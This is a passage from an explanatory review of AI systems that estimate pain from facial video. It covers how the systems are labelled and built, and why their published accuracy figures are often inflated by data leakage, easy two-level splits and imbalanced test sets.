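*EEG-Based Acute Pain Classification* (2025), a study of brain signals, argues for using the temperature of the stimulus as the label. The temperature has an exact time stamp, while a spoken rating arrives late, after the person has thought about it, and varies with their thoughts and feelings. The study accepts that temperature labels lose the finer gradations clinicians meet at the bedside. But the IASP definition of pain includes its emotional part, so a label that leaves this out describes the input to the nervous system, which is closer to nociception.

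The University of Magdeburg lists 20 of the 87 people in BioVid as showing no visible reaction to the heat. Each of them has 80 clips with heat, so 1,600 of the 6,960 heat clips (23%) are labelled as painful although the face shows nothing. A model can learn little about expression from those clips. The university suggests that researchers may also run tests without these 20 people, as long as they say so. Results for the remaining 67 then apply only to people whose faces react, but hospitals also have to treat patients whose faces don't.

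Other collections follow a similar plan. In MIntPAIN, 20 people received electrical stimulation, and researchers have trained models to sort the videos into five levels, as *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* records. X-ITE used heat and electricity on 134 people. In the 2025 edition of AI4Pain, a competition between research groups, the task was to assess pain from physiological signals.

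### The person's own rating

Of the four labels, a rating from the person in the video is the closest to felt pain, but few developers have trained systems on it. Lopez Martinez, Rudovic and Picard (2017) described their model, in *Personalized Automatic Estimation of Self-reported Pain Intensity from Facial Expressions*, as the first to estimate people's own ratings from their faces. By 2021, Prkachin and Hammal had counted only four such studies that used the shoulder archive.

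One reason for training on PSPI scores is that ratings are scarce. The archive has 48,398 frames with a PSPI score but only 200 clips with a rating. A rating also describes the worst moment of a clip without showing when it occurred. Bi and colleagues cut their one-minute videos into five-second pieces and gave every piece the rating of the whole video, although most pieces showed a nearly neutral face. Before training, they also removed the eight recordings in which PSPI and the rating disagreed most. This made the data more consistent, but a system in use would still be applied to patients like those in the eight recordings.

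A model trained on ratings can in principle use any visible cue, including the open mouth that PSPI leaves out. It also has to cope with people who show or rate the same pain differently. Lopez Martinez and colleagues gave each person an expressiveness score, the average over that person's clips of

(observer's rating + 1) / (own rating + 1)

A patient who rates her pain at 8 while the observer rates it at 2 gets an expressiveness score of 3/9, or 0.33. A patient who rates his pain at 2 and gets the same 2 from the observer scores 3/3, or 1. The model can then treat a slight grimace from the first patient as a sign of more pain than the same grimace from the second. The correction is rough, because the observer's scale stops at 5 and the patient's at 10. Even if the patient and observer both choose the top of their scales, the score is 6/11, or 0.55, so people in severe pain tend to be scored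 as inexpressive.

The method also needs earlier ratings from the same person, so it cannot be used for anyone who has never been able to give one. According to Prkachin and Hammal, another research group replaced the expressiveness score with age, gender and complexion. That removes the need for earlier ratings, but the model may then estimate patients' pain partly from their demographic group.

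Collecting more ratings would not solve this for the patients who need the software most. Newborns and people with advanced dementia cannot rate their own pain, so a model trained on ratings has to learn from people who can speak before it is used on these patients.

### An observer's rating

An observer can rate the pain of anyone, including a patient who cannot speak. Lucey and colleagues chose the observers' ratings as the label for whole clips so that their system would mimic a human observer. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for analysing faces, defines estimating pain from faces as predicting "observers' perceived pain states". This describes the task more accurately than "pain detection" does.

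In the 200 public clips, the observers' ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the patients' own ratings on the visual analogue scale, far above the 0.36 for PSPI and the average of 0.25 reported by Labus and colleagues. The choice of clips probably raises the correlation, because they include tests of both the sore arm and the other one, which widens the range of pain. Werner and colleagues count 109 clips of the sore arm, with an average rating of 4.8, and 91 of the other, with an average of 1.4. Still, a trained person who watches the whole clip may notice things that a sum of action units misses. Prkachin and Hammal find it surprising that so few developers use ratings of this kind, which take much less work than FACS coding. They suggest averaging the ratings of enough observers to get a reliable result.

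Raters can agree with each other and all be wrong, and the choice of rater also affects what a system learns to predict. *Event-Aligned Analysis of Multi-Rater Pain Assessments Using Continuous Wearable Physiology* (2026) compared reports from patients, nurses and clinicians, who often disagreed about when the pain had changed. Patients and clinicians disagreed most. An alert system trained on the clinicians' reports would go off at different times from one trained on the patients' reports.

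Observers' labels also made it possible to build a dataset for dementia. *SynPain* (Taati, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) describes University of Regina recordings, made in Canada, of 102 older adults at rest and during a painful phase. Trained evaluators scored 95 of them, 74 of whom were women. Of the 95, 47 had normal cognition, lived in the community and were 75.5 years old on average. The other 48 had severe dementia, lived in long-term care and averaged 82.5 years. The evaluators used both PSPI and PACSLAC-II, an observational checklist for older people with limited ability to communicate. For ethical reasons, the university cannot share the videos, so outside groups cannot check the labels or train on them.

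Even the resting phase of such recordings may not be a good example of "no pain". *Pain Expressions in Dementia* describes a similar procedure, in which older adults lay still for five minutes before a physiotherapist moved their limbs one at a time. Those who could rate their pain rated it 1.83 out of 10 on average at rest and 5.45 during the examination.

### One clip, several answers

The labels often conflict in the shoulder archive. Observers gave 92 of the 200 clips a 0, but patients gave a 0 to only 35. The patient therefore reported some pain in at least 57 clips (92 minus 35) where the observer saw none.

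Suppose that in one such clip a woman lifts her sore arm and marks 3 out of 10. The observer gives 0. The coders find tightened eyelids at 2 in a few frames and nothing else, so her PSPI peaks at 2. Whether she counts as being in pain depends on the label:

| Label | Her value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Her own rating, above 0 | 3 out of 10 | Pain |
| Observer's rating, above 0 | 0 out of 5 | No pain |
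| PSPI, above 0 | 2 | Pain |
| PSPI, 3 or more | 2 | Dropped from the data |
| The movement she made | Sore arm | Pain |

A model that flags this clip is right by her account and wrong by the observer's.

The labels can also give different severities for the same pain. Lucey and colleagues print the strongest frame from each of four clips. Two of these frames score 6 on PSPI, but one patient rated the pain at 9 and the observer gave 5, while the other patient rated it at 6 and the observer gave 2. A third frame shows fully lowered brows, fully tightened eyelids, a wrinkled nose and closed eyes, and by the formula it scores 15. That patient rated the pain at 7 and the observer gave 3, both lower than the 9 and 5 given for one of the frames that scored 6.

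A PSPI score can also indicate pain when there is none. Dai and colleagues looked at 20 BioVid volunteers and found that many kept their eyes closed for most of the experiment without moving their faces. Between stimuli, such a volunteer has a heat label of "no pain" but a PSPI of 1, which counts as "pain" under Green and colleagues' cut-off.

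## From video to pain score: how the models work

Whichever label developers choose, the software starts from video frames in which the face may be small, tilted or half in shadow. It finds the face, marks where its parts are, turns it to a standard position, measures its features, combines the measurements over time, and returns a class or a number. Each step uses only the output of the previous one, so an early mistake usually affects the final result.

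### Finding and straightening the face

Rezaei, Moturu and colleagues (2021) describe the early steps in unusual detail in *Unobtrusive Pain Monitoring in Older Adults with Dementia*. They used the shoulder archive and the University of Regina recordings of older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia.

A face detector draws a box around the face in each frame, and the program crops the picture to that box. The detector can fail when something covers part of the face, the light is poor, or the camera is at a steep angle. The researchers dropped every frame in which the detector found no face.

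A second program then marks 68 fixed points on the face, called landmarks, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the lips. The alignment step divides the face into small pieces between the landmarks and moves each piece to where it would be if the person were upright and looking straight at the camera. This works for a slight turn of the head, but when people turned further, the landmarks quickly became less accurate and the straightened faces were badly distorted. The researchers therefore labelled 1,740 frames by hand as front view or not, trained a small model on them, and used it to discard faces in profile. They also tried fitting a three-dimensional mask to the face, which caused less distortion at steep angles but took more computing and did not improve the pain scores.

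Only 65% of the Regina frames, 162,629 in all, passed both filters. The rest are unlikely to be a random sample. A physiotherapist was moving these people's limbs, some were sitting up from lying down, and Werner and colleagues count head movement itself as a pain behaviour. A nursing-home system that skips such frames should report that it has no reading, or staff may take the missing score to mean that the resident is comfortable.

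Lighting and camera settings also varied between recordings, so the researchers evened out the contrast in every frame.

Newborns' faces are even harder to track. According to *NeoLoc-68* (2026), landmark programs trained on adults do poorly in neonatal wards because medical equipment covers the face, the head lies at odd angles, and sudden movements blur the picture. Some of those movements are reactions to pain, so the software is most likely to lose the face when the newborn is in pain. The paper's new landmark program had the lowest failure rate of any program compared, but it still failed on 5.3% of the clinical test set.

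### Detecting action units

Some developers then have the software detect action units, as a FACS coder would, and feed them into a formula such as PSPI or into a classifier. Others train a network to predict the pain score directly from the image.

To measure action units, researchers often use OpenFace, an openly available toolkit. Version 2.0 estimates the strength of each action unit from the direction of edges in small patches of the image and the positions of facial landmarks. To adjust to the individual, it uses the average of the person's measurements over the video as their neutral face. If the person grimaces for most of the video, this neutral face includes part of the grimace. OpenFace also has no output for closed eyes (AU43), so researchers who want a PSPI score usually use its blink output instead.

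FaceReader, a commercial program sold by the Dutch company Noldus, detects 20 action units. Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic coding of facial expressions of pain*, compared its version 7 with two certified FACS coders on 400 five-second videos of 40 healthy adults, filmed while painful heat was applied to their legs. The human coders agreed with each other well, scoring 0.87 on an index where certification requires more than 0.70. FaceReader agreed with them much less. These are the results for the movements most relevant to pain:

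| Movement | Times coders found it | Times FaceReader found it | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered brows (AU4) | 393 | 300 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Raised cheeks (AU6) | 174 | 31 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Tightened eyelids (AU7) | 252 | 154 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Wrinkled nose (AU9) | 74 | 44 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Raised upper lip (AU10) | 151 | 40 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Parted lips (AU25) | 195 | 99 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
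| Closed eyes (AU43) | 56 | 136 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is here the share of the coders' findings that FaceReader also made. Precision is the share of FaceReader's findings that the coders confirmed. Across all 20 action units, recall averaged 0.36 and precision 0.43.

The misses matter because AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU7 (tightened eyelids) make up the narrowed eyes that were often the shoulder patients' only sign of pain. If software missed both, the face in the earlier PSPI example would score 6 instead of 10. The false alarms for closed eyes matter less, because they add at most 1 point. FaceReader may have been counting blinks, since pain researchers count closed eyes only when they stay shut for more than half a second.

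The test was also fairly easy. The researchers counted FaceReader as correct if it found the right movement at any point during a painful episode, whatever the movement's strength. They started with 126 people and excluded 9 without good frontal video, 17 whose glasses or hair covered part of the face, and 44 whose faces did not react reliably. Even so, precision was significantly lower for the older half of the sample, whose average age was only 52. Lautenbacher and colleagues conclude that such software is at best semi-automatic and that people still need to check its output. Earlier studies had found satisfactory agreement, but they used young actors posing emotions.

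OpenFace does no better on the faces of older adults. Rezaei and colleagues used its output to calculate PSPI for each frame and compared the scores with those of human coders. The correlation was 0.18, both for people with dementia and for healthy older adults. They also tried FaceReader, but it performed so poorly that they left it out of the comparison.

Newer tools are not reliably better. Wu and colleagues tested several on six collections of coded faces, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here runs from 0 to 100. OpenFace 3.0 scored 73 on one collection and 28 on another, while OpenFace 2.0 scored 48 and 70. Wu and colleagues' own toolkit, OpenAHBU, scored 74 and 67 on the same two and had the best result on five of the six collections, but it scored only 32 on recordings of very brief, faint expressions.

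OpenAHBU cannot calculate a full PSPI score either, because it estimates the strength of AU4, AU6, AU9 and AU10 but not of tightened eyelids (AU7) or closed eyes.

Lautenbacher and colleagues still prefer the action-unit approach because it is transparent. If lowered brows raise the score, a nurse can look at the brows and see whether the resident is in pain or squinting at the window.

### Learning from the picture directly

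A network can be trained directly on pixels, without a list of facial movements. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image to detect simple patterns such as edges or folds, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. Training adjusts the filters to bring the output closer to the labels.

Predicting PSPI directly avoids one source of error, because mistakes in several action units can add up in the formula. In an early comparison that Rezaei and colleagues cite, a model did better when it predicted PSPI directly than when it predicted the action units first. A network trained this way can also use cues that PSPI ignores. According to a 2026 review, *Facial expression recognition for emotion perception*, head posture and landmarks predicted severe pain after surgery better than action units did. But it is hard to tell which cue produced a given score, and it may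 have been something irrelevant, such as the lighting.

A single frame cannot show whether the brows have just come down or always look like that, so many models use a sequence of frames. Some add a recurrent layer, which carries a summary of earlier frames forward to the next. One such model used 30 frames, or one second of video, to estimate the pain level in the last frame. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* describes another that processes the sequence both forwards and backwards. Because it needs later frames as well as earlier ones, it cannot score a moment as it happens.

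Recurrent models need many different sequences to learn from, and pain researchers have few. Rezaei and colleagues rebuilt a published model that used the current frame and the nine before it. It had 30 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as their own model and overfitted badly, learning the particular faces in the training set instead of general signs of pain.

Many recent models use a transformer instead. It cuts the video into small blocks, called tokens, and calculates how much each token should influence each of the others. It can therefore link a brow movement in the first second with a mouth movement in the fourth. Transformers usually need even more data, so developers often start with a masked autoencoder, which hides parts of unlabelled videos and learns to fill in what is missing. They then need the scarce pain labels only for a final, much smaller round of training.

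### Comparing a face with itself

Rezaei and colleagues based their model on how human coders adjust to each person's resting face and look for movement. The model takes two pictures of the same person, a reference and a target. The first layer of a small convolutional network processes each picture separately, and the program subtracts one result from the other. The remaining layers estimate how much the PSPI score changes from the reference to the target, and the program adds this change to the reference's score to estimate the target's score.

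The design also produces more training examples from a small dataset. The average shoulder patient has 1,936 frames in the archive, which can form almost 1.9 million pairs. But the archive shows only 25 people, so the network learns a lot about how one person's face can change and little about how faces differ between people.

Besides PSPI, the network learned to estimate changes in individual action units and in the facial items of the PACSLAC-II checklist. When the researchers removed these extra tasks, the model did better on its training data but worse on new people, which is typical of overfitting.

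Comparing two pictures should help most with ageing faces. A deep crease between the brows can look like AU4, and a stroke can leave one side of the mouth lower than the other. Ageing skin also loses collagen and elastic fibres, which changes how visible a movement is, according to Taati and colleagues. Subtraction largely removes a crease that appears in both pictures and keeps a movement that appears only in the target.

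To test this, the researchers also trained a version with reference pictures of randomly chosen people. In both cases, they tested the model with references from the right person. The table gives the correlation with the coders' PSPI scores, frame by frame, for people whose faces were not in the training data:

| Version of the model | People with dementia | Healthy older adults | Shoulder patients |
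|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with references from random people | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Trained with references from the same person | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Same, without contrastive training | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The gain from same-person references was about twice as large in the two older groups as in the shoulder patients, which fits the explanation about ageing faces. A cruder correction, which subtracted each person's average face from every picture and used a standard network, raised the correlation from 0.32 to 0.50 in healthy older adults but only from 0.31 to 0.33 in people with dementia.

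Contrastive training, the other new element, teaches the network to separate proper faces from pictures that are not. The researchers made the improper ones by turning faces upside down or warping them. The last layer of the network multiplies a list of features, f, by a list of weights, w, for each output. Apart from a constant, the result is

output = |f| × |w| × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two lists when they are drawn as arrows. For a warped picture, training pushes cos θ towards 0, so the features have little effect on the output. For a proper face it pushes cos θ away from 0. The researchers added this goal to the usual one of reducing the squared error, with a weight of 0.05. It helped with dementia, made no difference for healthy older adults and slightly lowered the result for shoulder patients. It does not replace a check for unreadable frames, because a score that ignores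 the features could look just like the score of a calm face.

The researchers combined scores over time by taking the highest one in each stretch of video. With 20-second stretches, the correlation rose from 0.48 to 0.82 for people with dementia and from 0.58 to 0.70 for healthy older adults. Taking the maximum suits pain because it shows on the face in short bursts. An older system that averaged its frame scores did worse on whole sequences than on single frames. But the maximum is vulnerable to outliers. The Regina videos have 15 frames a second, so one badly distorted frame can determine the score for a 20-second stretch of 300 frames.

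### The pain-free picture

This method depends on a reference picture of the person without pain. In the tests, the researchers always chose frames that human coders had given a PSPI of 0. Nursing homes have no FACS coders, so the researchers suggest photographing each resident at rest on admission and assuming that the PSPI in that picture is 0.

That assumption will often be wrong. Pain is common in people with dementia, and a move into a nursing home may follow a fall or a hospital stay. If a woman's hip hurts even when she lies still, her face might have a PSPI of 2 when staff take her picture. If her face then reaches 3 during care, the model correctly finds a change of 1, adds it to the assumed 0, and returns 1. The researchers count a score of 2 or more as pain, so the system does not report pain. The worse her constant pain is, the more the model underestimates her score.

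The model could also make errors when a person's pain drops below its level in the reference. The researchers trained it only on pairs in which the target scored at least as high as the reference, so it has not learned what a relaxing face looks like.

The reference picture also becomes outdated. A resident may lose weight, have a stroke or stop wearing dentures, and the program could then mistake a lasting change for an expression. Staff could take new pictures regularly, for example after pain relief has had time to work, and average the results from several. In the tests, averaging the results from five reference frames instead of one raised the correlation for people with dementia from 0.45 to 0.48. But averaging only smooths out differences between frames, so it doesn't remove constant pain that shows in all of them.

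Taati and colleagues report that the model has since been tested on 65 healthy older adults and is being evaluated in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan, Canada.

### Designs from 2026

Three models from 2026 deal differently with the shortage of data and of visible signs of pain. *ReFace* (Gkikas, Fang and colleagues, 2026) changes only how the picture enters the network. It cuts each face into quarters and stacks them like sheets of paper, so that every token contains a small piece of each quarter. The model sorted 10-second videos from the AI4Pain competition into no pain, low pain and high pain. The videos came from 65 volunteers who received electrical stimulation.

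The stacked version was right for 56.00% of the videos from 12 people kept back for testing. The same network given a whole face got 49.67% at the same frame rate and 54.00% at its best frame rate. The bottom-left quarter alone reached 55.67%, with a quarter of the pixels. Who was tested made a bigger difference. On another 12 people, whom the researchers had used to choose the settings, the stacked version got only 45.00%, and its advantage disappeared when they sampled fewer frames per second. It is therefore unclear whether stacking helps with other faces.

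Bi and colleagues looked for signs of pain that an ordinary camera does not record directly. Pain can change blood flow in the skin, and so its temperature, but clinics rarely have heat cameras. Their model, ReMiX-MAE, is a masked autoencoder that first learns from recordings, without pain labels, of faces filmed by colour, heat and depth cameras at once. For each small patch of the face, the program picks three of five channels (red, green, blue, heat and depth) and records which ones it picked. It then hides some of the patches and trains the network to restore them, often with whole channels missing. After this training, the network can work with phone video alone. One version also generates its own heat and depth images from the colour picture.

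A generated heat image cannot contain anything the phone did not record, so it can help only if the network has learned which visible details go with warmer or cooler skin. On the 64 clinic videos left after cleaning, the gain was slight. With pain ratings divided into five bands, both versions put 19 videos in the right band. A model based on action units got 16 right, the same number as always choosing the most common band. With three bands, the better version got 29 right, the action-unit model got 30, and always choosing the highest band would have given 28.

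OpenAHBU, the toolkit from Wu and colleagues, makes existing methods easier to use. It has 11 functions for analysing faces and runs on an ordinary computer without programming. Its pain function classifies four seconds of video as "pain" or "pain-free", using one of four networks. The pain estimate can also use a result from another function, such as the action units or the expression, if the user switches that function on. The pain function was trained only on laboratory volunteers, from the BioVid and MIntPAIN datasets. Its accuracy was 76.40% on BioVid and 59.78% on MIntPAIN. The training code is public, so a hospital could retrain it on its own patients.

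General vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in text, might one day make special pain models unnecessary, but the evidence so far concerns action units and emotions, not pain. *Facial-R1* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o without extra training on two collections of coded faces. Its F1 scores for action units were 56.5 and 59.5, while most models trained for the task scored between 64 and 73, and three openly available general models scored between 17 and 41. Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) found that even advanced general models had trouble recognising emotions and did not beat specialised classifiers. GPT-4o is an old model, so its scores are weak evidence of how well current models can recognise pain in a face.

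### Adding signals from the body

Researchers also combine video with other signals. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so two electrodes can detect stress within seconds. An electrocardiogram or a clip on the finger measures heart rate. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp to measure oxygen in the blood near the surface of the brain.

The simplest way to combine video with bodily signals is to train one model per signal and average their scores. This still works if a sensor falls off, but it ignores how the signals relate in time. Developers can also join the measurements into one long list and train a single model on it. Newer systems use cross-attention, in which the features from one signal determine how much weight each part of the other gets. For example, a rise in heart rate could give more weight to video frames from around the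 same time. *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling* uses cross-attention after compressing the video and the bodily signals with separate masked autoencoders. *A Unified Tokenization Framework for Pain Recognition using Heterogeneous 3D Modalities* (2026) turns different types of signal into tokens in the same way, so one network can process them all.

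Adding a signal does not always help. Gkikas and colleagues list AI4Pain results in which a basic classifier scored 43.30% with fNIRS alone, 40.10% with video alone and 41.70% with both. A later transformer scored 52.60% with fNIRS, 53.67% with video and 55.69% with both. ReFace scored slightly higher than that combined result using only video.

Bodily signals are also no more specific to pain than the face is. Fear and exertion raise the heart rate and make people sweat, and beta blockers, which many older people take, slow the heart whether or not the patient is in pain. If a patient grimaces and sweats from fear, both signals suggest pain and the system becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Extra sensors help most when they fail for different reasons than the camera does. For example, they can still work when the patient's head is turned away.

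Staff also have to attach sensors to the skin. A model can instead estimate the pulse from the video, because each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin. Bi and colleagues cite a model that performed better on both the shoulder archive and BioVid because it learned to estimate the pulse as a side task. *Exploring Remote Photoplethysmography for Neonatal Pain Detection from Facial Videos* (2026) applies the same idea to newborns. However, the pulse signal in a video is very faint, and poor light or head movement can easily obscure it.

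A microphone needs no contact either, and it can pick up a groan from someone whose face is in the pillow. Software would have to distinguish the patient's voice from a neighbour's or the television, and it would not help people who are in pain but silent.

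## What the accuracy figures measure

Published accuracies for pain software range from below 30% to above 99%. Some models are better than others, but much of this variation comes from the tests, which differ greatly in difficulty.

Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, searched five databases and found 25 studies that used AI to assess adults' pain from their faces. The accuracies they list range from 66.9%, for a video transformer on the AI4Pain dataset, to 99.5%, for a system that also used sound. They did not combine the results in a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much in data, methods and measures. Few studies gave confidence intervals, and many lacked external validation, which means testing a system on data from a different source than its training data.

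Some entries in the review's table are wrong or doubtful. It lists one transformer system at over 96% on the shoulder archive and over 94% on BioVid. The source for that entry, *A Comprehensive Study on Pain Assessment from Multimodal Sensor Data*, reports about 96% on the shoulder archive but only 30.07% on BioVid videos. The 94% appears to be the F1 score of the shoulder model. The table also lists a combined network at above 89%, but Barua, Baygin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated detection of pain levels using deep feature extraction*, list the same network at 86% on the shoulder archive. Three of the reviewers' own studies are listed under each other's reference numbers.

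Cascella and colleagues rated 17 of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias and none as having a high risk. They adapted a checklist for randomised trials and gave the best rating to studies that clearly reported their data, methods and validation. A clearly reported test can still be too easy, and the 17 included the study of the system with the 30.07% result.

### The same faces in training and test

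A video contains many nearly identical frames. If researchers shuffle the frames and set some aside for testing, almost every test frame will closely resemble one in the training data. The model can then copy that frame's label without learning anything general about pain, a problem computer scientists call leakage.

Barua and colleagues divided 10,852 frames from the shoulder archive at random into ten parts, and tested their program on each part after training it on the other nine. The program gave each test frame the label of the single most similar training frame. If the frame next to a test frame in the video was also among the 10,852, it had a 90% chance of being in the training set. Accuracy was 95.57% across four bands of PSPI. *A Review of Automatic Pain Assessment from Facial Information Using Machine Learning* (2024) repeats this figure in its text without mentioning the random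 split. Green and colleagues' gender-fairness study also reports high scores with the same people in the training and test sets.

Two comparisons show what happens when the test faces are new:

- In *A Comprehensive Study*, a transformer got 97.04% on single frames from BioVid when the same people appeared in training and test. When it trained on one person and was tested on another, accuracy fell to 20%, which is what guessing among five classes would give. Training on only one person probably made the fall steeper.
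- Barua and colleagues describe two studies by the same group with 204 photographs of 26 newborns. Accuracy was 100% with the same babies in both sets and 90.2% with unseen babies, although the two programs differed slightly.

Leakage is easy to miss because it causes no obvious failure. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists its typical signs as unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and few confusions between classes.

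Dai and colleagues trained a network on 3,000 pain frames from the shoulder archive and about 21,000 pictures of emotional and neutral faces from the internet. It scored about 97%. But when they posed in front of a camera, it classed every face as "no pain", including the ones imitating pain. They wondered whether it had learned to recognise the 25 patients, so they trained a new network with 3,000 calm frames of the same patients added. It did not mistake these for pain, but it still missed all the posed pain. They concluded that it had learned only what pain looked like on those 25 faces.

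Leakage can happen even when nobody in the test data appears in the training data. Training usually runs in rounds, and a model gets worse on new faces if training goes on too long. Some researchers check the test score after every round and report the best one. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022), on software that reads very brief facial expressions, found that this can inflate results considerably. Using a separate group of people to choose when to stop training caused almost no inflation.

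In competitions, developers tune their models on a validation set and the organisers keep a test set for the final score. *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment* reports 78.99% accuracy from video on AI4Pain, but it used the public validation set as its test set. It lists two models by Prajod and colleagues at 59% and 60%. The Prajod group scored 49.00% on the competition's test set, according to Gkikas and colleagues.

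### No pain against the strongest pain

Many studies use only two of BioVid's five levels, no heat and the strongest heat. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) explains that earlier work found little facial activity at the lower levels. It also cuts the first two seconds from each clip of the strongest heat, because the face usually shows nothing yet. Wu and colleagues also used only these two levels when their toolkit scored 76.40% on BioVid in 2026.

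The table shows how accurately four systems distinguished between two pain levels and between all five. The researchers trained each system on 86 people, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until each of the 87 had been left out once.

| System | Two levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, video | 73.28% | 31.52% |
| Three-dimensional convolutional network, video | 77.50% | 34.30% |
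| Dual-stream transformer, video and bodily signals | 86.73% | 38.15% |
| Few-shot model, heart and skin signals | 85.75% | 35.49% |
| Guessing | 50% | 20% |

The first and third rows come from *Dual-stream transformer approach for pain assessment using visual-physiological data modeling*, and the second comes from a list in *Multimodal automatic assessment of acute pain through facial videos*. The last system is by Hihn, Eisawy and colleagues, who describe it in *Few-Shot Learning for Personalised Automated Pain Assessment* (2026).

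Some of the fall is inevitable, because guessing is harder with five choices. To allow for this, subtract the guessing rate from the accuracy and divide by the distance between guessing and 100%:

(accuracy − guessing) / (100 − guessing)

For the first transformer, this gives 47% with two pain levels and 14% with five. Its accuracy is therefore almost halfway from chance to perfect when it only has to separate the extremes, and about a seventh of the way when it has to distinguish all five levels.

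Most of the difficulty is in recognising intermediate levels of pain. The dual-stream paper also reports a test with three levels: no heat, the second of the four heats, and the strongest. From video alone, the model recognised 66% of the clips with the strongest heat and 37% of those with the second. Adding bodily signals raised overall accuracy from 50.64% to 54.37%, but reduced the share of second-heat clips recognised to 21%.

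Hihn and colleagues raised five-level accuracy from 35.49% to 40.06% by giving their model a few labelled examples from the person it was about to assess. The middle levels gained most, and two-level accuracy rose by only half a percentage point. A patient who cannot report pain cannot supply these labelled examples.

### When most frames show no pain

About 83% of the frames in the shoulder archive have a PSPI of 0, so a program that labels every frame "no pain" is right about 83% of the time and never finds anyone in pain. Barua and colleagues list one model with an accuracy of 84.15% on the whole archive, which is hardly better, and another with 76% on nearly all the frames, which is worse. The second model may still be the more useful one if it finds many pain frames in exchange for false alarms, but accuracy alone cannot show whether it does.

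The F1 score is more informative here. It is 0 for a program that never reports pain and about 0.29 for one that flags every frame. *Pain in 3D* lists two video models for the shoulder archive with high AUROCs, 0.86 and 0.87, but their F1 scores were 0.55 and 0.59. A model with an F1 score of 0.59 might, for example, find 59% of the pain frames, while 41% of its flags are false.

Many researchers discard most of the calm frames because training works better with a more even mixture. According to the 2024 review, this typically cuts the archive to 10,783 frames. If researchers also discard calm frames from the test set, most of the false alarms disappear from the results.

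This effect can be large, as Barua and colleagues' test illustrates. The test kept 2,483 of the archive's calm frames, and the model wrongly flagged 141 of them by giving them a PSPI above 0. It correctly flagged 8,341 of the 8,369 other frames, so 98% of its flags were right. With the same error rates on the complete archive, it would wrongly flag about 2,270 calm frames, and only 79% of its flags would be right. On a ward where people are in pain less often than in the archive, the share of false flags would be higher still.

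### A label taken from the face

PSPI is easier to predict than felt pain because it is scored from the same face that is shown to the model. Barua and colleagues provide an example, apparently without intending to. They also trained and tested their program on DISFA, a set of recordings of 27 young adults who watched video clips meant to stir their emotions and were not exposed to anything painful.

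The FACS codes nevertheless gave 31% of the 130,798 DISFA frames a PSPI above 0, compared with 17% in the shoulder archive, where people moved a painful arm. The DISFA share is still higher when only scores of 3 or more are counted, at 14% against 6%. Smiling, frowning and disgust use some of the same muscles as pain.

Barua and colleagues removed some of the calm frames from DISFA, leaving 39,182. The program put 96.06% of these in the right PSPI band, which the paper presents as accuracy in detecting pain intensity. But the program gave 78% of the frames a PSPI above 0. If none of the viewers was in pain, it was right about pain in only 22% of the frames.

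Both figures describe the same model and the same pictures, and differ only in the standard of comparison. Barua and colleagues conclude that the model could help doctors detect pain in patients who cannot communicate, but the DISFA result suggests that it would also classify amused or upset patients as being in pain.

### Tests on people the model has not seen

In person-independent tests on BioVid, most video models listed in the dual-stream and multimodal papers score between 62% and 78% at telling the two extreme levels apart, although two reach about 86%. Results on SenseEmotion, another dataset of people exposed to heat, are similar. Hihn and colleagues describe a video system by Thiam and colleagues that was tested on telling no heat from the strongest heat in 40 people. Its accuracy was 65.7% for heat on one forearm and 67.6% for the other. Training only on the people who most resembled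 the test person raised these figures to 66.8% and 67.8%. Accuracy was modest partly because some people's faces showed little.

Accuracy also varies widely between people, which an average doesn't show. The dual-stream model's average of 86.73% has a standard deviation of 11.67 points across the 87 volunteers. If their scores follow a bell curve, the model is right less than 75% of the time for about one volunteer in six. A hospital could not tell in advance which of its patients would have accuracy this low.

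The video transformer that Cascella and colleagues list at 66.9% accuracy on AI4Pain reached 79.9% on BioVid. Their table does not give the number of pain levels in either test. It also lists 51 participants for AI4Pain instead of the full 65, so the 66.9% may not be comparable with scores on the official test.

On that test, which has three classes and 12 unseen people, the best result that Gkikas and colleagues list is their own 56.00%, from July 2026. An earlier video transformer scored 55.00%. A difference this small means little with only 12 people, and Gkikas and colleagues did not test whether it was statistically significant.

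### Tests on another dataset

Testing a model on people it was not trained on, but who were recorded in the same laboratory, keeps the camera, lighting and kind of pain the same. A cross-dataset test changes these as well.

Dai and colleagues had only one model that worked on their own posed faces. It used action units, and they had trained it on the shoulder patients and on pictures of emotions. They ran it on 2,000 clips of 20 BioVid volunteers and counted a clip as pain if the model flagged at least one frame. On the training data, about 88% of its pain reports had been correct. On BioVid it flagged 56.75% of the clips with the strongest heat and 41.5% of those with no heat. If the two kinds of clip are equally common, it classifies 57.6% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%.

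When Dai and colleagues applied a stricter rule, requiring five flagged frames in a row, false alarms fell to 27.5%, but the model detected pain in only 38.5% of the clips with the strongest heat. For some volunteers it never detected pain at any heat level, and for others it labelled almost every clip without heat as pain.

The review by Cascella and colleagues reports a much better cross-dataset result, for a network that scored 98.8% on the shoulder archive and 78% on BioVid. Even after that large drop, 78% is surprisingly high, because most video models trained on BioVid itself do no better on unseen people, even when they only have to separate no pain from the strongest pain. The network may have had some further training on BioVid, or an easier split, but the review's table does not give enough detail to tell.

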